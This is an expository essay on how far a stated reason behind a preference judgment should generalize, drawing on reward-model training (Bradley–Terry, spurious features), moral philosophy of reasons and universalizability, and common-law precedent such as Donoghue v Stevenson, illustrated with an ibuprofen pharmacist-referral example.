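# How Far a Stated Reason Should Generalize Beyond the Judgment It Justified

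## One judgment, one reason and many possible rules

When a person judges one option better than another and says why, the reason may also indicate how they would judge other cases, or how they think others ought to judge them. It is often unclear which other cases the reason applies to, and this problem comes up in several fields. Moral philosophers dispute whether giving a reason commits a person to a general rule. Judges have to decide how much of an earlier court's reasoning binds them. AI developers face the same problem when they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, sometimes with a written explanation, and train models to extend those judgments to questions nobody has judged.

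Suppose a user asks an AI system about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the system produces two answers. The first is one sentence advising the user to take the smallest dose that works, for the shortest time. The second gives the same advice but is twice as long, uses bullet points, and ends by telling the user to ask a pharmacist first. A person compares the two and prefers the second "because it tells the user to ask a pharmacist". That clause is the *stated reason*, which is the consideration a person cites for a judgment, whether or not it caused the judgment.

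The reason is a good one. *Cautions with other medicines*, from Britain's NHS, lists medicines for high blood pressure among those that patients should mention to a doctor before starting ibuprofen. The risk depends largely on which tablets the user takes. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and clinicians use the name "triple whammy" for an NSAID taken with a diuretic and either of two common kinds of blood pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers. Studies reviewed in *Hospitalisations Related to the Combination of ACE Inhibitors and/or Angiotensin Receptor Blockers* suggest that this combination raises the risk of acute kidney injury. The AI system in this exchange has not found out which tablets the user takes, but a pharmacist can.

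The *scope* of a reason is the set of cases in which it is meant to count. At least four scopes fit what the person said, and they come apart on new questions:

| Does "ask a pharmacist" count in favour of an answer to this question? | Scope: this question only | Scope: drug interactions | Scope: all medical questions | Scope: all requests for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets | yes | yes | yes | yes |
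| Ibuprofen with warfarin | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Vomiting blood after a week on ibuprofen | no | no | yes | yes |
| Whether to sign a tenancy agreement | no | no | no | yes |

The person's judgment belongs in the top row, where every column agrees, so it can't be used to choose between them. The stated reason excludes rules that have nothing to do with pharmacists, such as "longer is better", which the preference alone would also fit, but it is compatible with all four scopes. It also leaves open what "pharmacist" meant. Nobody would send a tenant to a pharmacist, so the widest scope makes sense only if the word stood for "someone qualified". The person may well have meant a scope between the columns, something like "questions that turn on facts about the user's health which the system lacks, and that can wait until the pharmacy opens", without ever having put it into words.

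### Scope, weight and cause

Even if we knew the reason's scope, applying it would also require knowing its *weight*, which is how much it counts against opposing reasons in a case within that scope. Suppose one answer to the ibuprofen question sends the user to a pharmacist but wrongly allows ten 200 mg tablets a day, when the NHS limit is six. Another gives the right dose but doesn't mention a pharmacist. The reason clearly applies to this pair, but whether it should outweigh the dosing error depends on its weight.

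A learner can be right about whether a preference applies and wrong about how much weight to give it, or the reverse. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built 403 dialogues in which an assistant has information about its user. They specified in advance whether each piece of information should have no influence on the next answer, some influence, or the force of a requirement. They then planted errors in the answers and used language models to judge them. Four open-weight models detected between 29.5% and 70.5% of the answers that applied a preference outside its scope. They detected only 10.6% to 42.6% of the answers that gave too much weight to a preference that did apply, although the scoring for those errors was more lenient. Human annotators independently assigned levels of influence and matched the benchmark in 86.3% of cases, so the right level is not always obvious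 to people either.

The stated reason also may not have *caused* the judgment. Perhaps the length of the second answer impressed the person, and they thought of the pharmacist only when they had to explain themselves. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. On four trials each, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One of them had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", and then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

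Wu's experiment shows that people can give a sincere-sounding reason for a choice they never made. It does not measure how often ordinary reasons are false, and some participants who missed the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Even when a stated reason is false as an account of what caused a choice, that doesn't fully settle how far the reason should generalize. Someone swayed by an answer's length might still, on reflection, want every answer about drug interactions to mention a pharmacist. The cause matters a great deal for predicting that person's next choice, but less for following their considered standards.

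### Too far and not far enough

*Over-generalization* means applying a reason to cases outside its intended scope. Suppose a learner concludes that adding "ask a pharmacist" improves any medical answer, and a user reports vomiting blood after a week on ibuprofen. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* lists vomiting blood as a symptom of a stomach ulcer and tells anyone with possible serious side effects to call NHS 111, the urgent advice line. Sending this user to a pharmacist in the morning may cause a harmful delay. The same page does recommend a pharmacist or doctor for milder side effects that persist. The advice to ask a pharmacist therefore suits some medical questions and not others, even among questions about one drug's side effects.

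Advice of the form "see a professional later" can fail badly when the case is urgent. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. That rate is weak evidence about emergencies in general, because 28 of the 33 errors came from one asthma scenario and the tool made none in a supplementary set of textbook emergencies such as stroke. Nor did anyone trace the errors to a reason in the training data. The harm such errors can do is still relevant to the pharmacist example. The tool also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, but Ramaswamy and colleagues point out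 that this mainly uses up appointments, whereas the opposite error can delay life-saving treatment.

*Under-generalization* means failing to apply a reason in cases inside its intended scope. A learner that rewards advice to ask a pharmacist only when the user takes blood pressure tablets will give no credit for the same advice when a user on warfarin asks about ibuprofen. The NHS lists both medicines in its cautions about ibuprofen, along with several antidepressants, antibiotics and diabetes medicines. Ibuprofen can cause bleeding stomach ulcers, and warfarin hinders clotting. A user who receives only the dosing advice misses the warning that the person in the original comparison cared about.

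Language models make both kinds of error when using information about their users. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave models stored preferences that the context sometimes ruled out. When Gemma-4-31B-it only had to label each preference as applicable or not, it correctly excluded 99% of the inapplicable ones on one benchmark. When it had to write the reply, it used the inapplicable preferences so freely that a judge model scored the leakage at 9.44 out of 10. The model could evidently identify which preferences applied, but it did not act on this when writing the reply.

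Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, studied the opposite error, applying a preference too narrowly. They argue that people who state a preference with reasons may expect it to carry over to other topics. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. The models they tested, including GPT-5, did worse on these inferred preferences than on the original ones, though adding a sentence that reminded them to review the user's past preferences helped. Neither experiment compared preferences given with a reason against the same preferences without one, so both provide evidence about errors of scope in general, but not about how much a reason would have helped.

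### How a preference model learns from comparisons

A *preference model* is a model trained on comparisons to predict which of two options a person prefers. Developers call it a *reward model* when they use it to train another system. It gives each answer a numerical score, and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

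P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the whole dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

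The pharmacist comparison can go through this machinery by hand. Let the score be a weighted sum of features, and let the second answer have three that the first lacks: a referral to a pharmacist, greater length, and bullet points. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the difference in scores is simply

w(referral) + w(length) + w(bullets)

A weight of 2 on any one of the three features (the referral, length or bullet points) and 0 on the other two predicts the observed choice with probability 0.88. If all the weights start at zero, one ordinary training step raises all three by the same amount, because each weight changes in proportion to how far the two answers differ on that feature, and they differ equally on all three.

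Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that one comparison supplies at most one bit of information. People fill in the rest with background knowledge. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that small classes or the liberal arts had something to do with it, rather than Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. The standard Bradley–Terry model lacks this background knowledge and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible contributor to the choice.

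Even if the stated reason sets the weights on length and bullet points to zero, its scope is still ambiguous. "Contains a referral" can stand for four different features: a referral in reply to this question, to a drug-interaction question, to a medical question, or to any request for advice. All four are 1 for the second answer and 0 for the first, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. If the model puts its whole weight of 2 on the medical version, then for the user who is vomiting blood it will prefer the pharmacist answer, with probability 0.88, to an otherwise equal answer that says to call 111, unless it has learned something about 111 from elsewhere. If it puts the weight on the drug-interaction version, it will give the two answers equal probability.

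A model can also over-generalize when no reason is stated. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the training objective includes the label but not the considerations that decided it or their relative importance. If many preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail and politeness on all questions, even those where they are irrelevant.

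### Spurious features and out-of-distribution tests

Length and bullet points in the example are *spurious features*, meaning they accompany the preferred option in the training data but are not why the person preferred it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define the term more strictly in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A feature is spurious, relative to a given distribution of cases, if the expected true quality of an answer does not depend on it once the question and all the other features are fixed. A feature can therefore be relevant in one set of cases and spurious in another. For example, a referral to a pharmacist improves answers about drug interactions but not answers about train times.

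More data of the same kind will not expose a spurious feature. If every referral in the dataset appears in the longer answer, a thousand comparisons are no better than one at showing whether the referral or the length was preferred. Correcting by hand for a suspected spurious feature can also cause problems. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a small language model against a reward model, the responses became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

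Another remedy is to add comparisons in which the feature should make no difference. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes pairing two answers with a question that neither addresses and labelling the pair a tie. A reward model that has wrongly learned to favour bullet points is then trained on examples where they don't affect the label. The same method could show where a reason stops applying. If the two ibuprofen answers were attached to a question about train times and labelled a tie, the widest reading of "ask a pharmacist" would no longer fit the data.

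An *out-of-distribution test* uses cases that differ systematically from the training cases, and it can reveal errors that an ordinary test misses. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models to prefer a simulated robot that handled the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour. On test cases drawn the same way, a standard Bradley–Terry model working from images scored 83% on picking up the cube and 100% on pulling it. When the colours were swapped, its scores fell to 17% and 5%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was relying on colour in most of the swapped pairs.

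The pharmacist example needs two tests. The first would use pairs in which the short answer contains the referral and the long one does not, to show whether the model had learned about referrals or about length. A model could pass that test and still extend the referral too far or not far enough, so the second would ask about overdoses, warfarin and tenancy agreements.

### What each kind of evidence can show

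Philosophical argument can clarify what someone who has given a reason must also accept to be consistent, but it can't show what a particular annotator had in mind. Court decisions are a long record of people working out how far other people's reasons extend, including how to distinguish holdings, which bind later courts, from nonbinding dicta. But judges write knowing that others will look for rules in their opinions, and few annotators write with that expectation. Formal models of precedent let us derive exactly what a decision and its reason imply for a new case, once someone has listed the relevant facts.

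In theories of learning from explained examples, a single case can justify a rule if certain conditions hold, one of which is that the learner's background knowledge is already correct. When that knowledge is uncertain, the learner can choose a scope by weighing probabilities and the harm of possible errors, but someone has to estimate both. Experiments on people measure how speakers and listeners treat reasons, which is weak evidence about how they should treat them. Experiments on text classifiers, preference models and language models can measure whether training on reasons reduces errors in new cases, but they cannot establish that the intended scope was right, because the experimenter chose it when labelling the test.

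## Whether giving a reason commits a person to a general rule

Suppose the person who preferred the longer ibuprofen answer "because it tells the user to ask a pharmacist" compares two answers about ibuprofen and warfarin, and prefers the one without the referral. Some philosophers would say this person should explain the difference, because giving a reason in one case commits the speaker to it in others. Others would say no explanation is needed yet, because a fact that favours an option in one case can be irrelevant in another, or even count against the option.

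### Reasons are broader than decisions

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued for the first view in *Giving Reasons*, a 1995 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, and restated the argument in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A man carrying an umbrella explains that the forecast is for rain. His answer picks out a kind of day, and it implies that he will carry an umbrella on other days of that kind. A doctor who prescribes a statin because the patient has high cholesterol has likewise said something about a whole class of patients. The argument has roughly four steps:

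1. A reason describes the case by some feature, and other cases share that feature.
2. To offer the feature as a reason is to claim that it supports the decision, and the claim contains no restriction to this case.
3. The speaker has therefore implied that the feature supports the same decision in the other cases.
4. Hearers reasonably rely on this, much as they rely on promises, so the speaker owes them either the same treatment next time or an account of the difference.

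The resulting commitment is only presumptive. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend then asks him to support another charity that does the same. Schauer can reply that the charities differ in some other way, or that he has run out of money, but he can't call the question irrelevant. Similarly, the doctor can withhold a statin from the next patient if something else outweighs the high cholesterol. The speaker has conceded that the reason counts in other cases, but not how much it counts.

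Step 4 needs an audience that relies on what it hears. Courts have such an audience, but few annotators expect one. Steps 1 to 3 apply to annotators too, though they establish less than they seem to. Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, imagines someone who throws out a yoghurt because its expiry date is long past. They wouldn't apply this reason to all food, because they wouldn't worry about flour, or even to all yoghurt, because they would sniff one expensive brand first. They come to suspect that the date matters only for products they don't know.

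None of these answers shows that throwing out the yoghurt was a mistake. The owner's first sentence gave a sincere reason for doing so, even though it would be a bad general rule. Stevens accepts that anyone who claims a justification is committed to there being *some* general norm behind it, but denies that they must be able to formulate it. Most everyday arguments leave premises unstated. Someone who weighs several considerations can also be confident in the overall judgment while being unsure how strong each consideration is, whether the decision depended on it, or whether it was a good reason at all.

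### Universalizability

The English philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion from the meaning of moral words. Lemasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that Hare's early work tied the thesis to rules of descriptive meaning. The word "red" applies to a thing because of what the thing is like, so anyone who calls one thing red must also call red anything that resembles it in the relevant respect. Hare thought that "good" and "ought" work partly in the same way, since people apply them to things because of features those things have. So a person contradicts themselves if they make opposite moral judgments about two situations that they admit have all the same universal properties.

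"Universal" here rules out references to particular individuals, so "but this time it's me" does not count as a difference. The encyclopedia article *Richard M Hare* gives the example of a promise. If it is wrong for one person to break it, it would also be wrong for the other if they swapped roles and nothing else changed. The thesis also applies outside morality. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare discussed what makes a strawberry good, and the same reasoning should cover a judgment that one answer is better than another.

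Giving a reason strictly commits a person to a universal rule, but the rule can be as narrow as they like. *Freedom and reason* (Hare, 1963) presents universalizability as a logical thesis from which no substantial moral conclusion follows. "A referral improves answers to any medical question" is universal, and so is "a referral improves answers to people over sixty who take ramipril and ask about ibuprofen on a Sunday". All four scopes of the pharmacist reason could pass Hare's test, provided that "this question only" is replaced by a description of the question. A person who treats two cases differently must accept that they differ in some relevant way, but neither that person nor a learner can work out from the thesis which differences are relevant.

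### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, described his conclusions as the mirror image of Hare's. He defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a consideration can favour an act in one case and count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour may be a reason to make it, but if the remark would also be offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, and in some company it may be a reason to keep quiet.

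Dancy's case of the borrowed book, which Nate Jackson (2016) retells in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, shows how this differs from ordinary outweighing. I borrow a book from you, which is normally a reason to return it to you. Then I learn that you stole it. It seems clear that I don't owe you anything for failing to return it, not even an apology. I would owe you something if I still had a reason to give it back to you and the owner's claim were simply stronger. Dancy concludes that I no longer have that reason. Your being entitled to the book is an *enabler*, a condition that has to hold for the borrowing to count as a reason to return it, but not a further reason itself. The theft is a *disabler* because it means you lack that entitlement.

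If this is right, step 3 of Schauer's argument fails as it stands. "I borrowed it" remains true after I learn of the theft, but it supports returning the book only while the enabler holds. I would not have mentioned the enabler when I gave my reason, since people rarely list what they take for granted.

Another of Dancy's cases is weaker. A father hurts his daughter while pulling a pin out of her heel, and Dancy denies that the pain counts against the act. But a painless method would have been better if there had been one, and it is hard to see why unless the pain still counts against the act to some degree.

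A general reply to holism is that the full reason was perhaps "I borrowed it from someone entitled to it", which is false of the stolen book and so never switches from counting for an act to counting against it. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples are all of non-ultimate reasons, and that some principles do look invariant, such as that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. A problem with the appeal to full reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is that if a reason includes every condition on which it depends, the same reason will seldom recur. On both accounts, the words "I borrowed it" are on their own an unreliable guide to the next case, so the dispute makes little difference to someone who has only those words.

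Dancy went further and defended *particularism*, the view that moral thought does not depend on general principles. Holism alone does not establish this. It is only the claim that a reason can count differently in different cases, so it is compatible with a given reason counting the same way in every case anyone will ever meet. Exceptions can also follow rules. One reading of Kant combines holism with a principle. On this reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when the act is consistent with the categorical imperative, his basic test of right action.

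### The additive fallacy

A reason that always counts in the same direction may still matter more in some cases than in others. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticizes what he calls contrast arguments, in which a philosopher compares two cases that differ in one factor and draws a conclusion about that factor in every case. In a well-known example from James Rachels (1975), Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the child already drowning in the bath and watches. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

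The inference assumes that if a factor makes no difference in one pair of cases, it makes none in any other. Kagan traces this assumption to the view that each factor makes a separate contribution and that these contributions add up. *The Significance of Value Additivity* defines value as additive when the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and gives the counterexample of tasty ingredients that combine into a disgusting dish.

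Self-defence is a moral counterexample to the idea that a factor has the same weight in every case. Most people think it is much worse to kill a bystander than to let one die. But killing an attacker, when nothing else will save your life, seems no worse than letting the attacker die. Suppose killing rather than letting die makes an act 10 points worse. An additive theory subtracts 10 points in both cases, while a theory that multiplies can weight the 10 points by 1 for the bystander and by 0 for the attacker, and so subtract nothing for killing the attacker.

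The weighted-sum preference model of the previous section has the same problem. Let R be 1 if an answer contains a referral, and U be 1 if the question is urgent. An additive score gives the referral the same value everywhere. Adding a term for the combination allows it to vary:

score = 2R − 5RU

A referral now adds 2 points to an answer when the question isn't urgent and takes away 3 when it is. But the ibuprofen question wasn't urgent, so RU is 0 for both answers, and training on that comparison wouldn't change RU's weight of −5. Large neural networks can easily represent such combinations, but neither the comparison nor the stated reason gives any evidence about them.

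### Patterns and defaults

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that if reasons depend this much on context, it may seem surprising that anyone learns to use them. We judge an act wrong when we hear that it breaks a promise, judge it right when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and return to our first verdict when we learn that many more people died as a result.

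A holist might welcome these reversals, but people who understand the word "right" can follow them and apply the word to new cases, even though they learned it from a limited number of examples. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe without moral vocabulary, those examples would not help a learner judge new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that some pattern must connect the non-moral descriptions of acts to the verdicts. Some particularists deny this and call the moral "shapeless" with respect to the natural. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) offers a limited defence of their position.

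The argument counts against the idea that nothing carries over from case to case, but it does not show that each reason always counts the same way. Cullity and Holton note in *Particularism and Moral Theory* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that a reason counts for an act in one case and against it in another, because the pattern may lie in how features combine. People may also follow a pattern they cannot state, as native speakers do when they hear that a sentence is ungrammatical. A learner can therefore expect many judged cases to reveal a pattern, but one case and its reason may reveal only a small part of it.

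Treating reasons as *defaults* keeps general rules while allowing exceptions. Dancy himself says that some considerations have a default status. When pain is bad, its badness needs no further explanation, but when it isn't bad, something must explain why. John Horty, an American philosopher and logician who has also modelled legal precedent, developed a formal theory of defaults in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). It consists of facts, defaults of the form "if X, presume Y", and a priority ordering of the defaults. When X is true, it *triggers* the default and is a reason for Y. Another triggered default with higher priority and a contrary conclusion *defeats* the first. Some defaults can also *exclude* others from consideration, and if the first is excluded, X is no longer a reason at all.

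Three defaults are enough for the pharmacist example:

- **d1:** if an answer tells the user to ask a pharmacist, presume it is the better one.
- **d2:** if the user has dangerous symptoms and an answer says to call 111 now, presume it is the better one. This takes priority over d1.
- **d3:** if the question has nothing to do with medicine, exclude d1.

For ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, only d1 applies, so the answer with the referral is preferred. For the user vomiting blood, suppose one answer refers them to a pharmacist and the other tells them to call 111. Then d1 favours the first answer, d2 favours the second, and d2 defeats d1. The referral is still a reason for the first answer, but it is outweighed. For the tenancy agreement, d3 excludes d1, so the referral is no reason at all. A learner using Horty's theory can therefore represent mistakes about a reason's weight (defeat)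 separately from mistakes about its scope (exclusion). Because the same fact can be a reason in one case and not in another while the defaults stay fixed, the theory accommodates Dancy's holism and keeps general principles.

A learner should apply a reason unless it finds something that defeats or excludes that reason. This is risky if the learner's list of defaults is incomplete. Without d2, for example, a learner following the theory would give the pharmacist answer to the user who is vomiting blood.

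### Preferences as rankings of properties

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who work on decision theory, approach the question from the side of choice. In *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013) they start from the properties of the options. In any context only some properties motivate the agent. Call the set of these M, and let M(x) be the properties in M that option x has. Then the agent's preferences in that context satisfy

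x is at least as good as y if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

where ≥ is a single ranking of sets of properties that stays the same in every context. Dietrich and List prove, under a technical condition on which sets can motivate, that such a ranking exists exactly when preferences obey two axioms. One is that the agent is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. The other is that if M grows by properties that neither option has, the preference between those two options doesn't change.

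Suppose the referral, R, is the only property that motivated the person in the ibuprofen comparison. Their choice then shows that {R} ranks above the empty set. As long as M stays the same, the theory predicts that they will prefer the answer with a referral in any new pair where only one has it, including a pair about warfarin. It also predicts that they will be indifferent if both answers have a referral, however much the answers differ in length.

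Suppose the user is now vomiting blood, so the person also comes to care about E, telling the user to call 111. Choosing between a pharmacist answer and a 111 answer means comparing {R} with {E}, and the ibuprofen choice is no evidence of how the person ranks those two. The person keeps the old preference between two answers that both lack E. For the tenancy question, R may drop out of M, which makes the person indifferent between answers that differ only in the referral. The ranking of sets also need not be additive. Even though {R} ranks above the empty set, {R, E} can rank below {E}, perhaps because telling someone to do two things in an emergency slows them down.

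On this theory, a stated reason is evidence that one property belonged to M on one occasion. It supports a prediction about new options only if the same properties will motivate the person again. A learner can't determine from the theory alone when M changes, and if M could change freely between contexts, almost any series of choices would fit the theory.

### What to presume about the pharmacist

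On Schauer's view, the person who rejected the referral in the warfarin comparison owes an explanation. They may have a good one, perhaps that the answer they preferred already told the user not to take ibuprofen and to ring the clinic that manages the warfarin. A learner that follows Schauer should presume that the reason counts wherever its words apply, and require a justification for any exception. But the words apply almost everywhere. The clause doesn't mention drugs or illness, and read literally it covers the tenancy agreement. The umbrella example seems easy because everyone already knows what umbrellas are for.

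Hare's thesis supports a much narrower presumption, that the reason counts in cases with no relevant differences. The reason would then apply to another user with the same tablets and the same question. To extend it to a case with warfarin in place of the blood pressure tablets, the learner would have to know whether that change is relevant.

A holist would ask what made the referral worthwhile. The unspoken scope suggested earlier gives three conditions: the system lacks some fact about the user's health, a pharmacist can find it out, and the user can safely wait. All three can hold for the warfarin question, but the user vomiting blood can't wait, and a pharmacist can't help the tenant. These verdicts are sensible, but the clause doesn't state the conditions, so the learner has to get them from somewhere else.

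Dancy denies that people need principles to rely on one another. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, a review of his 2004 book, contrasts Gerry, who is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, with Patty, who is predictable because she reliably assesses the relevant reasons. But to predict Patty in a new case, an observer has to assess reasons roughly as well as she does. A learner that can't do this should, on Dancy's view, presume nothing from the clause alone. That would keep it from wrongly extending the reason to the user who is vomiting blood, but also from rightly extending it to the user on warfarin. Asking the person about those two cases would help the learner more than adopting either presumption.

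## How courts separate binding reasons from passing remarks

A learner that is unsure what the person meant about the pharmacist may be able to ask, but judges usually can't ask an earlier court what it meant. They have to work out from its published opinion how far its reasons extend to later disputes. In common law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, the doctrine of precedent requires courts to follow certain earlier decisions as part of the law (*Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

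The *holding*, or *ratio decidendi*, of a judicial opinion is the part of the court's reasoning that binds later courts. A *dictum* is a statement in the opinion that does not bind them, though they may find it persuasive. Hoffstadt (2025), in *What is necessary and what is wise*, compares a holding to a boss's command, which it is insubordinate to disobey, and a dictum to a boss's suggestion, which it may be unwise to ignore. Judges can decline to follow a holding by *distinguishing* the precedent, which means finding that the new case differs from it in a relevant way.

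If the ibuprofen comparison were a court case, "it tells the user to ask a pharmacist" would be part of the reasoning behind the judgment. If the person had added that answers about tenancy agreements should mention a solicitor, that would be a dictum, because nobody had asked about a tenancy. Both statements are easy to classify. Most of the difficulty in law comes from statements that cover the case before the court but also many others.

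### The snail in the ginger beer

The standard example is the House of Lords' decision in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), formally titled *M'Alister (or Donoghue) (Pauper) Appellant; and Stevenson Respondent*. In August 1928, a friend bought May Donoghue a ginger beer in a Scottish café. Donoghue drank some of it, and when her friend poured out the rest, the remains of a snail floated out of the opaque bottle. Donoghue said she became ill, and she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson. She couldn't sue the café for breach of contract, because her friend had paid. The Lords had to decide only whether Donoghue would have a claim against Stevenson if her allegations were true. They ruled by three votes to two that she would.

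Lord Atkin, one of the three, gave a narrow reason and a broader one. Under the narrow reason, a manufacturer who intends a product to reach the consumer unaltered, with no reasonable possibility that anyone will examine it on the way, owes the consumer a duty to take reasonable care in preparing it. Under the broader reason, the *neighbour principle*, people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours, meaning those so closely and directly affected that the person acting ought to have them in mind.

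The legal scholar Julius Stone used *Donoghue v Stevenson* in *The Ratio of the Ratio Decidendi* (1959) to show that a decision and its facts do not determine a rule, because each fact can be stated at several levels of generality. The dead snail could be described as a noxious foreign body or as any noxious element. The opaque bottle of ginger beer could be a container of something to drink or a movable object. Stevenson could be a manufacturer or anyone who had worked on the object, and Donoghue could be a woman in Scotland, a consumer or a human being. Four descriptions for each of five facts would give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible rules, and Donoghue would have a claim under all of them.

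Some of these rules form a ladder:

| Who owes a duty of care to whom | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|
| Makers of ginger beer, to people who may swallow snails from opaque bottles | Courts soon went beyond it |
| Makers of food and drink in sealed containers, to consumers | The Privy Council went beyond it in 1935, in a case about underwear |
| Makers of common household articles, to anyone in the household who uses them | Lord Atkin gave soap and ointment as examples |
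| Makers of any product that nobody is likely to examine on the way, to consumers | The Privy Council adopted it as the holding in 1935 |
| Anyone who works on a product, including repairers, to its users | The English Court of Appeal held lift repairers liable in 1941 |
| Everyone, to anyone they can foresee injuring and ought to have in mind | The House of Lords treated it as a presumption in 1970 and became more cautious by 1990 |

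The underwear case was *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills*, in which a man developed dermatitis from chemicals left in the wool. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, repeated Lord Atkin's rule about manufacturers and called it the ratio of *Donoghue*. According to the Supreme Court of Western Australia's *Fundamental Errors in Donoghue v Stevenson?* (2014), a speech, the Privy Council thought the other two majority judges had agreed with Lord Atkin on this rule. The Privy Council did not count the neighbour principle as part of the ratio.

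The neighbour principle became important anyway. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders had escaped from their supervisors and damaged a yacht. Lord Reid said that the principle ought to apply unless there was some justification for excluding it, so he was treating it much as Horty treats a default. Twenty years later, in *Caparo Industries v Dickman*, the Lords considered whether auditors owed a duty to investors who had relied on a company's accounts. They preferred to extend liability step by step, by analogy with situations where courts had already recognized a duty.

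By the standards of 1970, a learner that stopped at the manufacturer rule would have generalized too little. The neighbour principle, taken literally, would have been too broad at any time. An adult who watches a stranger's baby drown in shallow water can foresee the death, yet English law generally imposes no liability for failing to help, a point made in the Supreme Court of Western Australia speech. Judges set the eventual boundary over several decades, as new kinds of case arrived, and nobody could have worked it out from the 1932 opinion.

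Lord Atkin warned judges against stating propositions of law more widely than necessary, because a wide statement may leave out essential factors. He thought that in tort law only the actual decision should carry authority, which would mean that his own most famous sentences were not binding.

### Four tests for finding the holding

Arthur Goodhart's *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1930) proposed that a later judge should identify the facts the earlier judge treated as material, and take the holding to be that those facts lead to that decision. The earlier judge's wording of the rule is not conclusive. Goodhart presumed that facts about person, time and place are immaterial unless the judge indicates otherwise, so in *Donoghue v Stevenson* it doesn't matter that Donoghue was a woman or that the café was in Scotland. But Lord Atkin did treat it as material that nobody could inspect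 the ginger beer between the factory and the glass, so the test produces something close to the manufacturer rule.

Stone's ladder is the main difficulty for Goodhart. A judge has to describe a fact before deciding whether it was material. Lord Atkin thought it mattered that something was in the bottle, but the material fact could have been a snail, a contaminant or a defect. Sometimes the opinion settles which description to use. Lord Atkin's partly does, because his examples include poisoned chocolates and harmful soap. But then the later judge is relying on the earlier judge's words, which Goodhart wanted to make less important.

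Most American courts apply a different test, under which a statement is a holding only if it was necessary to the outcome. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020) found that the US Supreme Court has recently used "necessary" in at least four ways. The holding may be the bare proposition that the outcome follows from the facts, the main rationale for the outcome, any condition without which the outcome would have been different, or any proposition on the court's route to the outcome. For *Donoghue*, the bare proposition is near the bottom of the ladder, the main rationale is probably the manufacturer rule, and the court's route may well include the neighbour principle.

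It is hard to say that any general statement was strictly necessary to a decision. The neighbour principle wasn't, because the narrower manufacturer rule would have been enough to decide the case. The manufacturer rule wasn't either, because a rule about drinks would have been enough, and so would a still narrower rule. A court that takes this argument far enough can avoid being bound by almost any reason. Tyler imagines a court that overturns a conviction for riding a tricycle in a park where vehicles are banned, on the ground that human-powered objects are not vehicles. If the holding is only that these facts lead to this outcome, a second court can still convict a cyclist, provided it finds some other explanation for the tricycle decision.

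*Defining Dicta* (Stearns and Abramowicz, 2005) proposes a definition meant to keep more of the court's reasoning. A holding consists of the propositions along the court's chosen *decisional path* that the court actually decided, that are based on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment. Everything else is dictum. Because the definition depends on the path the court took, a proposition can be part of the holding even if a narrower rule would have been enough. The tricycle court's reason would therefore be part of its holding, and the cyclist would go free.

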